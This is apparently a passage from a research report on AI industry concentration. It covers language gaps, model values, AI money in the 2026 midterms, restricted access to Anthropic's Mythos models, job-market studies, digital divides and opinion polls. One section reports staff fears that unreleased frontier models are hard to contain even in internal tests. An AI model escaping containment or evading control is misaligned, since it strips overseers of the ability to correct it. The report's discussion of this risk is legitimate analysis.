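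A shortage of text explains much of the gap. *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026) found that models did better in African languages that had more data available. In one simple task, sorting texts by topic, Gemini 2.0 did about as well in Swahili, Zulu, Kinyarwanda and Amharic as in English, but worse in Wolof and Yoruba. The supply of text partly depends on money, though, since a company could pay people to write and translate texts in Wolof if it expected enough customers.

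Poor tests also account for part of the measured gap. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (2025) reports that GPT-5 lost 17.6 per cent of its accuracy on a mathematics test when the questions were in French, even though French has plenty of text and rich customers. The paper argues that mistranslated questions and scoring details distort such results.

None of this points clearly to concentration. In the round-trip test, Google's models came first and second on the hardest chains, while open-weight models from OpenAI and the much smaller Moonshot AI passed less than 3 per cent of the time. Company size did not consistently match how well the models served speakers of neglected languages.

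### Whose values models express

If developers built their own or their governments' values into models, Chinese and American models should give different moral answers. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (Haslett, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared ten models from each country with thousands of Chinese and American people who had answered the same two questionnaires. One covered moral priorities such as care, loyalty and authority, and the other covered how justifiable people found 19 actions, including divorce, euthanasia and casual sex. Each model answered 20 times, and the researchers measured how closely the pattern of its ratings matched each person's, on a scale equivalent to a correlation.

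All 20 models answered more like Americans than like Chinese people. On the questionnaire about justifiable actions, the models' average similarity to Americans was 0.30 higher than their similarity to Chinese people, and this gap was only about 0.03 smaller for models from Chinese companies. Asking the questions in Chinese, or telling the model that it was Chinese, narrowed the gap only slightly.

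This fits poorly with the idea that models express the values of whoever controls them, because the Chinese government has required since 2023 that Chinese models embody "socialist core values". Haslett and colleagues suggest three other causes. About half of the text on the internet is in English, Chinese developers may have trained models on the outputs of American ones, and models are typically trained to avoid harm, which matches American respondents' strong emphasis on care. Even in a market with many developers, these three causes would leave most of the world with models that reflect the views of a minority.

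The study doesn't show that Beijing's rule has failed. Its questions were about private morality rather than the Communist Party's right to govern, so a model could answer like an American on divorce and still follow the official line on politics. Survey answers may also differ from what a model says in a long conversation.

The US government has used its purchasing power instead. In July 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that met standards of truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. The order did not govern what companies sell to the public, but a developer that wants federal contracts may find it cheaper to train one model for everyone. Both governments therefore have some influence over model outputs, though China's is much broader.

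### AI money in the 2026 elections

AI companies and their investors spent heavily on the 2026 US midterm elections, mostly through super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited sums on campaigns as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) reports that AI and cryptocurrency groups together spent $250 million, including $170 million from crypto. That leaves about $80 million from AI.

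The industry was divided over regulation. Leading the Future, a network that favours rapid development and lighter regulation, raised $80.8 million, according to Citation Needed, White's campaign-finance tracker. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen gave $12.5 million of it in a single day. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a non-profit that supports AI safety rules. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reported that Public First Action had more than $50 million in hand in April and that Anthropic was its only disclosed donor. At least $30 million must therefore have come from donors whom the law does not require it to name. By late June, groups favouring safety rules had outspent their opponents by nearly $28 million to $22 million, according to Fortune (2026).

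Sledge's analysis of federal filings in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026), summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), found that the two networks spent $50.7 million on primaries. They used $21.3 million of that to support or oppose Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who had written an AI regulation bill and who lost his race for Congress. Leading the Future also sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, which a watchdog alleges broke disclosure rules.

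Win rates make the spending look more effective than it was. In the primaries, 25 of the 28 candidates whom Leading the Future backed had won by the time an article on the website of Rep. Lieu's office was published, and Bores was Public First Action's only loss. But a group can raise its win rate by funding candidates who would have won anyway. White documents this strategy for the main crypto network, which won all 74 races where its candidate was the favourite but only 10 of 18 competitive ones.

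The general election was a harder test for the AI groups, and they did badly. By late October they had put only 5 per cent of their direct spending into contested general-election races. Stan (2026) reported in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that their biggest bet, in that state, lost, as did most of the Republicans they supported.

The money can still be useful when the donors' side loses elections. Other legislators saw what happened to Bores, and some may decide not to introduce an AI bill to avoid a $20 million fight. That effect would be hard to measure, because it would consist of bills that nobody introduced. Bores's defeat is poor evidence of it, since he might have lost without the spending.

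This campaign supports the first link in that large fortunes made it possible. But rival companies and investors opposed each other, which gave politicians on both sides of the regulation debate a source of funds. Anthropic's position isn't purely altruistic either, because a company that already spends heavily on safety can afford new rules more easily than a start-up can. Whether its interests differ from the public's depends on what the rules require.

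### Who may use the strongest models

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and declined to sell it to the public. Instead, it gave selected organisations access through a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic named 11 outside launch partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software.

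The safety argument is that defenders needed time to fix flaws before attackers could exploit them. Anthropic reported that the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It expected other developers to match these abilities soon.

Sceptics saw the announcement as marketing. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* compared it with OpenAI's promotion of GPT-2 in 2019, when OpenAI also publicised the model's dangers while withholding it. Later results make it hard to dismiss the danger as invented. By June the partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), which also announced about 150 new participants. Anyone who uses the repaired software benefits, including people who will never use Claude.

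Unequal power is a concern even if the company acted in good faith. Anthropic, a private company, decided which organisations could inspect their own software with the best available tool, and several of those it chose were its suppliers, investors or business partners. These companies also run software that billions of people depend on, so choosing by commercial ties or by safety would have produced much the same list. The inclusion of the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports free software, is easier to explain by safety alone. The restriction was also short. On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

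The US government soon took part in these decisions. Anthropic's successor model, Mythos 5, became unavailable after its launch, and notices on Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page later announced that export controls on it had been lifted. The company then restored access for a set of American organisations, with the government's approval. The government's involvement made the decision more accountable to American voters, at least in principle, but not to users elsewhere, who could influence neither the company nor the government.

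A longer restriction may follow. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen sources who described a widening gap between what the companies' models can do and how well people can control them. According to *Anthropic and OpenAI Staff Question Whether Their Most Powerful AI Models* (Faisal, 2026), staff are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use, offer narrower products with limited outside access, or stop training more powerful models.

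These options have very different effects on power. If a company stopped training, it would give up an advantage along with the danger. If it kept its best model internal, it could extend its lead out of public view. Internal use is also not clearly safe. The sources said the strongest models were hard to contain even in internal tests, and Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

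A company's conduct may offer some clue to its motives. A company mainly worried about safety should restrict its own use of a dangerous model and let independent inspectors examine it, while one that wanted an advantage would keep outsiders away and let its engineers use the model as much as they liked.

### Benefits that reach beyond the owners

The public also benefits greatly from AI companies. OpenAI alone serves around a billion people, and anyone with an internet connection can use a capable chatbot for free. Unrestricted open weights were the second most common form of release for notable models in 2025, according to Stanford HAI. Free access also benefits the companies, because it attracts future subscribers and supplies data.

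Some of the companies' research has spread just as widely. In Strauss and colleagues' sample, company papers received an average of 78 citations each and university papers 22, so other researchers evidently find the companies' work useful. Google's AlphaFold program predicts the shapes of proteins, and the company and a European research institute have put more than 200 million of its predictions online for anyone to use.

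An opinion article in Reason magazine, *The Coming Techlash Could Kill AI Innovation Before It Helps Anyone*, objects that laboratories pursue artificial general intelligence and measure progress with tests that have little to do with public needs, such as difficult mathematical proofs. It suggests testing whether a model suits people with different learning styles and cultures. But a model that reasons better can help with many tasks its developer never planned for, and customers pay partly for broad ability. The objection is stronger for people with little money, because subscriptions and corporate contracts are poor measures of their needs.

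### Whether concentration is the cause

The research evidence mostly compares companies with universities, so it cannot separate the effects of concentration from those of the profit motive. Comparing the five large companies with many small ones could help separate them. If the small companies also published a lot about coding errors and little about misinformation, breaking up the large ones would probably not change what companies research.

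An experiment could help separate the effect of scarce computing power from that of employers' preferences. Public computing programmes usually receive more good applications than they can support. If a programme chose among qualified applicants by lottery, researchers could later compare the topics of winners and losers. If the winners shifted towards neglected questions, this would suggest that dependence on companies for compute had been holding that work back. If their topics stayed the same, habit, training or academic fashion would be a more likely explanation for the neglect.

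The causal role of concentration is easier to see in the case of access. If ten other developers had offered a model as capable as Mythos Preview in April 2026, Anthropic's decision to restrict access would not have kept anyone from using a model that capable. Because so few companies could build one, Anthropic had power over who could use the technology, whether or not it used that power well.

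## Job losses and unequal access

AI has probably made it harder for young Americans to start careers in some occupations, but it has not caused mass unemployment. Access to AI is very unequal and largely follows existing inequalities in income, schooling and internet connection. There is little evidence that concentration among developers caused either problem.

### How researchers measure the effect on jobs

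Most studies start from AI exposure, the share of a job's tasks that AI could perform or speed up. Researchers take a list of the tasks in each occupation, usually from a US government database called O*NET, and rate each task. Eloundou and colleagues (2024) counted a task as directly exposed if a language model could at least halve the time it takes without lowering the quality. A common version of their score gives half credit to tasks that would also need extra software:

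exposure = (E<sub>1</sub> + 0.5 × E<sub>2</sub>) / N

Here E<sub>1</sub> is the number of directly exposed tasks, E<sub>2</sub> the number that need extra software, and N the total. A job with ten tasks, four directly exposed and two needing extra software, scores (4 + 1)/10, or 50 per cent.

A high score doesn't mean anyone uses AI in the job or that the job will disappear. A lawyer who can draft a contract in half the time might need fewer assistants or attract more clients. Some researchers therefore prefer records of actual use. Anthropic's Economic Index matches conversations with Claude to occupational tasks and separates conversations where the user hands over the work from those where the user and Claude do it together. These records cover only Claude's users, who may not be typical.

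Researchers can estimate AI's effect on employment by comparing occupations more and less exposed to AI before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, a method called difference-in-differences. If employment rose 4 per cent in the less exposed occupations and fell 6 per cent in the more exposed ones, the estimated effect would be −6 − 4, or −10 percentage points. This estimate is correct only if employment in the two groups would otherwise have changed at the same rate. The sharp rise in interest rates in 2022, for example, may have hurt technology companies, which employ many exposed workers, more than hospitals.

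The choice of data also affects the results. Payroll records cover millions of people every month, but only at companies that use a particular payroll provider. Government surveys represent the whole population but reach few people in any narrow group, such as 23-year-old programmers.

### Young workers in exposed occupations

The best-known evidence of harm comes from Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen's *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025). They used records from ADP, the largest US payroll provider, and sorted occupations into five groups by exposure to AI. Between late 2022 and September 2025, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations fell by 6 per cent, while employment of older workers rose by 6 to 9 per cent.

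Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested whether young people in AI-exposed jobs had simply worked for struggling companies. They controlled for everything that affected a whole firm in a given month, which in effect compares workers at the same firm. The young workers' relative decline in employment was still 16 per cent. This control cannot remove a shock to one type of job within a firm, such as the end of a hiring boom for programmers, but the pattern also held when the researchers excluded technology firms or computer occupations.

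Young workers' employment declined in occupations where people mostly use Claude to automate tasks, but grew in those where people mostly use it to assist their own work. That fits Acemoglu's argument that automation and assistance affect workers differently. But the same model was available in both kinds of occupation, so the difference doesn't show that developers chose the wrong direction for AI.

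An August 2026 update by the same researchers, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, found that the gap had widened. Employment of young workers in highly exposed occupations was 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with that of their peers in less exposed ones, compared with 15 per cent a year earlier. Because the gap compares two groups, it can be larger than the share of jobs lost. If employment grew from 100 to 110 in the less exposed occupations and fell from 100 to 89 in the exposed ones, the gap would be 1 − 89/110, or 19 per cent, but only 11 per cent of the exposed jobs would have gone. Most of the adjustment came from less hiring rather than more departures.

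The update also weakened the causal claim. The gap shrinks when the researchers account for education, some of the divergence began before AI was widely used, and national surveys show smaller gaps than the ADP sample. After improvements to the data, the estimates that control for firm-wide hiring also became more sensitive to technical choices, which is a serious weakness because those controls were the best defence against rival explanations. However, the gap kept growing long after interest rates peaked, so interest rates alone are a poor explanation.

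*Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, uses a different measure of exposure, comparing graduates by college major, and reports a similar result. Among the most exposed new graduates, initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13 per cent, partly because these graduates moved into lower-paying sectors.

Older workers may be less likely to lose their jobs but have more trouble finding new ones when they do. According to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar*, Goldman Sachs found that displaced workers aged 35 and over were hit hardest, with job searches lasting about five weeks longer. This is compatible with the payroll data, because a company can stop recruiting juniors and keep most of its experienced staff, while the few it dismisses struggle to find equivalent work. Experience also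 seems to help less in occupations that employ few graduates, where Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that exposed workers fell behind up to the age of 40.

The effect on pay is less clear. In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, Edlich and Slok (2026) compared 321 occupations using observed Claude use. In the highly exposed ones, they found a 6.7 per cent decline in real wage growth after 2023 and no detectable change in employment. The decline was 10.7 per cent for the lowest-paid quarter, and there was no significant effect for top earners. This is almost the reverse of the ADP results, in which employment changed and base pay did not. The difference may be partly because averages for a whole occupation hide a fall in employment among its youngest workers. An occupation's average wage can also change when its mix of workers changes, even if nobody's own pay does.

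### Studies that find little effect

Danish records avoid that problem because they follow the same people over time. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 exposed occupations, including accountants, journalists and software developers. They linked the answers to official records of pay and hours up to December 2024, then compared chatbot users with similar non-users, and workplaces that encouraged chatbot use with those that didn't.

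Average effects on earnings and hours were close to zero, and the estimates ruled out effects larger than 2 per cent. This was true even for people who used chatbots every day. In an earlier version of the study, *Large Language Models*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) estimated average time savings of only 3 per cent, or about an hour of Denmark's standard 37-hour week. Most users spent the time they saved on other tasks. Where employers promoted chatbots, about 17 per cent of users had taken on entirely new tasks, such as checking AI output, compared with 8 per cent where employers did nothing.

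The most important evidence on the second link comes from Denmark, where Humlum and Vestergaard found the same early-career decline in exposed occupations, but it was no worse at firms that had adopted chatbots. This counts against the simple explanation that companies adopt AI and then stop hiring beginners. But AI could still contribute to the decline at firms without chatbots, which might delay hiring because they expect to adopt them soon, or lose customers to firms that already have. The comparison is also imperfect because about 40 per cent of workers had used chatbots at work even where their employer offered no encouragement, tools or training.

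More recent US data are also reassuring about graduates as a whole. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, used the government's monthly household survey up to August 2026. They found that recent graduates' unemployment did not spike that summer compared with earlier summers, and did not rise significantly relative to older graduates or to young people without degrees. The official unemployment rate excludes people who have given up looking for work, so Fairlie and Wu also counted those who said they wanted a job. This broader rate was nearly two percentage points higher, but it did not rise significantly either.

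The Yale Budget Lab, a policy research centre, tracks the whole workforce with an index of how much its mix of occupations has changed:

D = ½ (|a<sub>1</sub> − b<sub>1</sub>| + |a<sub>2</sub> − b<sub>2</sub>| + … + |a<sub>n</sub> − b<sub>n</sub>|)

Here a and b are each occupation's percentage share of workers at the start and the end. If three occupations go from 50, 30 and 20 per cent to 45, 30 and 25 per cent, D is 5, so 5 per cent of workers would have to switch occupation to restore the old mix. In its first report, in October 2025, the lab found that the mix had changed only slightly faster since ChatGPT's release than in the early years of the internet, and that the change had begun before the release. This is good evidence against a sudden upheaval by that date. It provides little evidence about beginners, because the index does not change when a firm hires an experienced programmer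 instead of a new one.

### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement arises because the studies measure different groups of people. Suppose a fifth of new graduates have highly exposed majors and their employment rate falls by 5 percentage points. If nothing changes for the others, the rate for all new graduates falls by only 1 point, which a household survey could easily miss. Some of the affected graduates would also take worse jobs or continue studying, and neither group counts as unemployed. Fairlie and Wu's result and the Census Bureau paper's can therefore both be right.

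The studies also define contact with AI differently. An exposure score applies to everyone in an occupation, so it captures effects that spread between firms, but it also captures unrelated changes in that occupation. Comparing adopters with non-adopters removes much of the influence of those unrelated changes but misses effects that reach both groups. For example, a fall in the market price of translations would hurt translators whether or not their own employer used AI.

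The Danish result is strong evidence about early chatbots but weak evidence about today's systems, because the records end in December 2024, when most people used AI through a chat window. Agents that can finish a day's programming on their own came later, and the American gap widened between mid-2025 and mid-2026.

Taken together, the studies indicate that the job market has worsened for young workers in occupations exposed to AI, and that AI is plausibly part of the cause. They don't show a general collapse in employment or establish how much of the worsening for young workers would have happened without AI.

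### What the national totals show

The totals cited most often in public debate measure very different things. Most of the figures below come from *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026), which reports estimates by Goldman Sachs economists.

| Measure | Figure | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| US unemployment rate, November 2026 | 4.0% | Leaves out people who have stopped looking for work |
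| Change in US payroll jobs, November 2026 | −6,000 | Combines every cause of gains and losses |
| Layoffs attributed to AI, May 2023 to October 2026 | 208,000 | Relies on employers' explanations and omits unfilled jobs |
| Net drag on employment in AI-affected industries, June 2026 | 11,000 a month | Depends on a statistical model |
| Data-centre construction jobs above trend since 2022 | 319,000 | Work ends when the buildings are finished |

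Subtracting 208,000 layoffs from 319,000 construction jobs would not give AI's net effect on employment, because the first figure is a count of announced layoffs and the second is an estimate of how far construction employment has risen above its usual trend. The new jobs also go to different people, in different places, than the ones who were laid off. A graphic designer who loses her job cannot easily become an electrician on a building site several states away.

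Low unemployment rules out a large national shock, but it is less encouraging than it looks. The rate fell to 4.0 per cent in November because the labour force shrank by about 178,000 people (Rainey, 2026, *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*). The labour force had shrunk by a million over the previous year. Some economists interpret this as a shortage of workers rather than of jobs, and neither interpretation depends on AI.

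A moderate AI effect would also be almost invisible in these totals. The drag Goldman estimated, 11,000 jobs a month, would amount to 132,000 jobs in a year. Even if all those people stayed unemployed, the unemployment rate would rise by less than 0.1 percentage points in a labour force of about 170 million. The same loss could be painful if it fell mainly on customer service, marketing, graphic design and parts of the technology industry, where Goldman sees the weakest employment. *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs* (Wilkins, 2026) cites an August report in which the bank described the effects as limited to a narrow set of industries and workers.

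### Why employers' explanations are weak evidence

Goldman's count of AI layoffs averages about 5,000 a month over 42 months. In recent years, US employers have typically laid off or discharged more than 1.5 million people a month for all reasons. The count would be small by comparison even if every layoff in it were correctly attributed to AI, and there are good reasons to doubt many of those attributions.

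Layoffs caused by weak sales worry investors, but the same layoffs can sound like good news if the company says AI has made it more efficient. Fortune's *90% of executives say AI hasn't boosted productivity* (2026) reports that some companies are cutting jobs anyway. The executives who made cuts may be among the few who saw a benefit, but a productivity gain that so few executives have noticed is unlikely to explain layoffs across the economy.

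AI can also lead to layoffs without automating the work, because a company may cut jobs to pay for more chips and software. Andy Challenger, of the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas, said in April that the money for those roles was being replaced, whether or not the jobs themselves were.

The monthly figures vary too widely to track what AI can do. Challenger's firm counted a record 38,579 cuts attributed to AI in May and only 1,265 in October. In November the number jumped to 20,992, or 28 per cent of all announced cuts, according to a Chinese financial news report, CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026). A few large announcements can determine the monthly total, and some are plans for years ahead. Procter & Gamble, for example, said in November that it would reduce its product-supply workforce by 20 to 30 per cent by 2030.

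Part of the longer trend may be due to a fashion for blaming layoffs on AI. Cuts attributed to AI reached 142,393 in the first 11 months of 2026, up 160 per cent on the year before, according to CFi.CN. Over the same period, total announced cuts fell by 41 per cent, to 692,510, according to Blumenfeld (2026), in *Challenger Report*. More than half of that fall came from government, where cuts had been exceptionally high in 2025. AI's share would rise without any increase in the total if employers were relabelling ordinary layoffs, but also if AI layoffs were growing while other layoffs declined, so the totals do not show which explanation is correct.

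Layoff counts can also understate the effect. They miss vacancies that managers decide not to advertise and teams that shrink as people retire. Since the payroll study found that reduced hiring accounts for most of the shortfall among young workers, employers' announcements may be missing the main way AI affects jobs.

In November, consumer goods makers and insurers joined technology companies in citing AI for layoffs, and they connected it to long-term plans, as Challenger observed in Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026). If those companies maintain their output after the cuts, their attribution of the layoffs to AI will be more believable.

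### Access to the internet and AI between countries

The most basic digital divide is still in internet access. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for digital technology, estimated that about 6 billion people, or three-quarters of the world's population, were online in 2025. The share was 94 per cent in high-income countries and 23 per cent in low-income ones.

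AI use shows a similar pattern. Microsoft estimates that 24.7 per cent of working-age people in the Global North used generative AI in the second half of 2025, compared with 14.1 per cent in the Global South. In the first half of the year, the figures were 22.9 and 13.1 per cent. Microsoft bases these estimates on data from its own products, adjusted for differences in devices, internet access and population.

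The divide widened in percentage points, from 9.8 to 10.6, but the northern rate was about 1.75 times the southern rate in both periods. Percentage-point gaps often grow while a technology is spreading, then shrink as the leading regions run out of new users. Two measurements six months apart cannot show whether AI will follow that pattern.

Anthropic's Economic Index uses a different measure, a country's share of Claude use divided by its share of the world's working-age population. A country scores 1 if the two shares are equal. In September 2025 Singapore scored about 4.6, India 0.27 and Nigeria 0.2. Across countries, a 1 per cent higher income per person was associated with a score about 0.7 per cent higher. At that rate, a country ten times as rich as another would use Claude about five times as much per person (10<sup>0.7</sup> ≈ 5). Claude is an expensive product used heavily by programmers,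 so these figures probably exaggerate the gap in overall AI use.

In January 2026, Anthropic reported that AI use was becoming more even across US states but that poorer countries showed no sign of catching up. This suggests that the international divide is persisting, but not necessarily that it is growing.

### Gaps within countries

Within rich countries, AI use varies by age and education. The Pew Research Center found in early 2025 that 58 per cent of American adults under 30 had used ChatGPT, compared with 10 per cent of those aged 65 and over. About half of those with a university degree had used it, compared with 18 per cent of those with no more than a high-school education. Use has risen a great deal since then, so these figures are a better guide to who started first than to the size of the gap today.

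Young, educated people are thus the most likely to use AI and, in some occupations, the most likely to lose opportunities because of it. Job losses and digital divides have so far often affected different groups, although the second link treats them as burdens on the same people. A retired farm worker may have no access to AI and no job for it to threaten, while a new computer science graduate may use it all day and still fail to find work.

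Employers can reduce the gaps in use. Humlum and Vestergaard's 2025 version found that workplace schemes narrowed demographic gaps in chatbot take-up. Where Danish employers encouraged use and provided their own chatbot and training, 93 per cent of workers had used AI at work. People with training and support also reported greater benefits, so such schemes matter for the skill level of the divide as well as for access. Workplaces with these schemes may have differed in other ways, but a training course is much easier to provide than a university degree.

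Access at work also depends on the size of the employer. According to a Census Bureau survey cited in Goldman's report, 25 per cent of US establishments use AI, rising to more than 60 per cent in computing and publishing. Most workplaces with more than 250 staff expect to be using it in six months, while adoption growth has slowed in those with fewer than ten. If AI raises productivity, large firms may gain an advantage over small ones even when both can buy the same model.

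Language adds to the divide, since models perform worse in languages with little written material online. Microsoft found lower AI use in countries where these languages are dominant, even after accounting for income and internet access. Use can rise quickly when models improve. AI use in South Korea rose from about 26 to 31 per cent in half a year when models improved in Korean in 2025, though government support and popular image tools also contributed.

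### Whether concentration causes these problems

Ownership of frontier AI does not determine access to it, since people in the countries that own the leading developers do not use it most. Microsoft ranked the United Arab Emirates first in late 2025, with 64 per cent of working-age people using AI, and Singapore second, with 61 per cent. The United States came 24th, with 28 per cent. The Emirates and Singapore have none of the leading frontier developers, but both are rich and well connected, and their governments have promoted AI for years.

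Low-income countries had poor internet access long before a few companies dominated AI, and having fifty competing developers would not change that. Falling prices have also removed some of the barrier to access that concentration would normally create, and large companies offer free versions of their products that a small developer could not easily afford to run.

Concentration affects access when a company or government decides to exclude people. Anthropic does not offer Claude in China or Russia, and US export controls limit who can buy advanced chips. Open-weight models can partly fill the gap. Microsoft estimated that people in Africa used DeepSeek, a free Chinese chatbot built on open models, two to four times as much as people in other regions. This suggests that price and availability were keeping some people from using American products. These people had an alternative, but it came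 from China, the other country that dominates the field.

The link to concentration is even weaker for job losses. None of the employment studies compares AI from dominant developers with AI from small ones, and an employer can automate customer service with either a free open-weight model or a paid subscription.

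## What surveys show about hostility to AI

In good surveys, more Americans view AI negatively than positively, regardless of how the question is worded. In other countries, the wording can reverse the result. Most Americans expect AI to destroy jobs, but many of them don't call it harmful overall. There is little sign that dislike of AI has turned into dislike of technology in general.

### How Americans answer different questions

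*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five American surveys from 2026. Pew Research Center, Quinnipiac University, the Annenberg Public Policy Center and Ipsos each ran one, and Gallup ran the fifth with Bentley University. All five chose people at random instead of accepting volunteers, who can give very misleading results. In one poll of volunteers, 20 per cent of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth. When Pew put the same question to a random sample, only 3 per cent did.

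| Survey | Adults | Choice | Negative | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, June | 3,488 | More concerned or more excited | 52% | 9% |
| Bentley–Gallup, May | 3,270 | More harm or more good | nearly 40% | 9% |
| Annenberg, June–July | 1,320 | Negative or positive effect on the US over ten years | 42% | 17% |
| Quinnipiac, March | 1,397 | More harm or more good in daily life | 55% | 34% |

In the fifth survey, by Ipsos in October, 17 per cent called AI "extremely bad" for society and 2 per cent "extremely good".

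Survey answers depend a lot on whether people can choose a middle option. In Pew's survey, 37 per cent said they were equally concerned and excited. Gallup and Quinnipiac both asked whether AI does more harm or good, but Quinnipiac pressed people to pick one. The share answering "harm" was about 15 points higher in Quinnipiac's survey than in Gallup's, and the share answering "good" was 25 points higher. Many people in the middle may therefore favour AI when they have to choose. The comparison is rough, because Quinnipiac telephoned people and asked about their own daily lives, while Gallup surveyed people online.

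In a poll of 2,140 adults that the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC ran in late September, 64 per cent thought AI was developing too fast, 8 per cent thought it was developing too slowly, and about a quarter thought the pace was right (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). The margin of error was 2.9 percentage points.

Pew Research Center had asked a similar question in February but included "not sure" as an answer. *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that 63 per cent chose "too quickly", 19 per cent "at about the right pace", 2 per cent "too slowly" and 16 per cent "not sure". Offering "not sure" seems to draw people mainly from the two milder answers, although opinion may also have changed in the seven months between the polls. YouGov (2026), which recruits volunteers online, found in May that 71 per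 cent chose "too fast".

People can think AI is developing too fast without being hostile to it. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) note in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that even leaders of frontier AI companies have called for a slowdown so that regulation can catch up.

In its September poll, which Roser cites, Quinnipiac asked about a more extreme fear: "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" Of those polled, 38 per cent were very concerned and 35 per cent somewhat concerned. The 38 per cent is a better guide to strong fear than the combined 73 per cent, because a person who thinks extinction very unlikely can still be somewhat concerned that AI "could potentially" cause it.

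Opinion of AI has become more negative, but not steadily. Pew found that Americans who were mainly concerned about AI outnumbered those who were mainly excited by about two to one in 2021 and by more than five to one by June 2026. Gallup (2026), however, found that attitudes improved for two years before worsening in 2026. The share who said AI does more harm than good then rose from 31 per cent to nearly 40 per cent, according to Semafor.

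### Whether fear for jobs goes with dislike of AI

If job losses make people hostile to AI, which is the third link in the hypothesis, people who expect such losses should like AI less. The Bentley–Gallup survey suggests that expecting job losses often does not turn people against AI. Nearly eight in ten people expected AI to reduce the number of US jobs over the next decade, but only about half that number said AI does more harm than good. Even if everyone in the second group also expected job losses, at least about half of those who expected losses did not consider AI harmful on balance.

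Expecting others to lose their jobs is also different from fearing for one's own. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told Ortutay and Sanders his main concern was job losses, including his own, and that he could picture self-driving trucks running day and night. A retired teacher might make the same prediction about trucks and feel much less strongly about it.

General surveys include too few people who have lost work to AI to show much about their views. The United States has about 270 million adults, so a random sample of 2,140 would be expected to include fewer than two of the people in Goldman's count of 208,000 AI layoffs. Even if the true number were ten times as high, the sample would include about 16, too few for a reliable comparison.

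A correlation between job fears and dislike of AI would still not prove that one causes the other. Suppose half of the public distrusts large companies. In that half, 80 per cent fear for their jobs and 80 per cent dislike AI. In the other half, 20 per cent fear for their jobs and 20 per cent dislike AI. Suppose also that, within each half, the fear has no connection with the dislike. The share who dislike AI would then be:

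- among people who fear for their jobs: (0.4 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2) / 0.5 = 68 per cent
- among everyone else: (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2) / 0.5 = 32 per cent

The 36-point gap would come entirely from distrust of companies. Pollsters can compare people with similar levels of trust, but they can't do this for every trait that might matter. Dislike of AI can also come before the fear of losing a job, since someone who already resents AI may be quicker to believe it will take hers. Interviewing the same people before and after a layoff would help show which came first, and randomised experiments can rule out pre-existing differences between people.

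### Age, party and other grievances

Data on young adults best support the idea that job fears contribute to hostility to AI. Young adults face the weakest hiring in occupations exposed to AI, and nearly half of those aged 18 to 29 in the Bentley–Gallup survey said AI does more harm than good. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that Generation Z, the youngest adults, were the most pessimistic about jobs.

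Other results on age fit less well. In January, a Fox News poll of registered voters found that people aged 65 and over were more likely than those under 30 to say that AI was moving too fast, although most people in the older group have retired. Young people's concerns also extend beyond jobs. Pew surveyed 5,273 adults in October, and Park (2026), in *Americans’ Views of AI Turned More Negative in 2026*, reports that young adults were driving a rise in concern about the environment and education.

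Party loyalty is another possible cause. In the AP-NORC poll, 76 per cent of Democrats and 54 per cent of Republicans said AI was developing too fast. The gap was much smaller in a YouGov poll at the end of May, with 71 per cent of Democrats and 66 per cent of Republicans saying so. Different pollsters can get different results, but if the gap did grow that much in four months, changes in the job market are unlikely to explain it. Politics is a more likely explanation, because President Trump opposed a slowdown and AI became an issue in the midterm elections. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found in September that 53 per cent of Democrats and 29 per cent of Republicans considered the risks of AI very serious.

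In a Politico poll described in RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence*, 29 per cent named higher electricity costs as their biggest concern, 24 per cent named blackouts and 21 per cent named job losses. This ranking depends partly on how the pollster divides the list of concerns. Electricity costs and blackouts together account for 53 per cent, but splitting job losses into layoffs, lower wages and fewer entry-level openings might have drawn more people to work-related answers.

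### Education, access and use

Some evidence from within countries supports the idea that digital divides make people wary of AI. Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025), a survey of 25 countries, found more concern among older people, people with less education and those who used the internet less. These groups overlap, because older people in many countries have had less schooling, so the survey doesn't show that poor access causes the concern.

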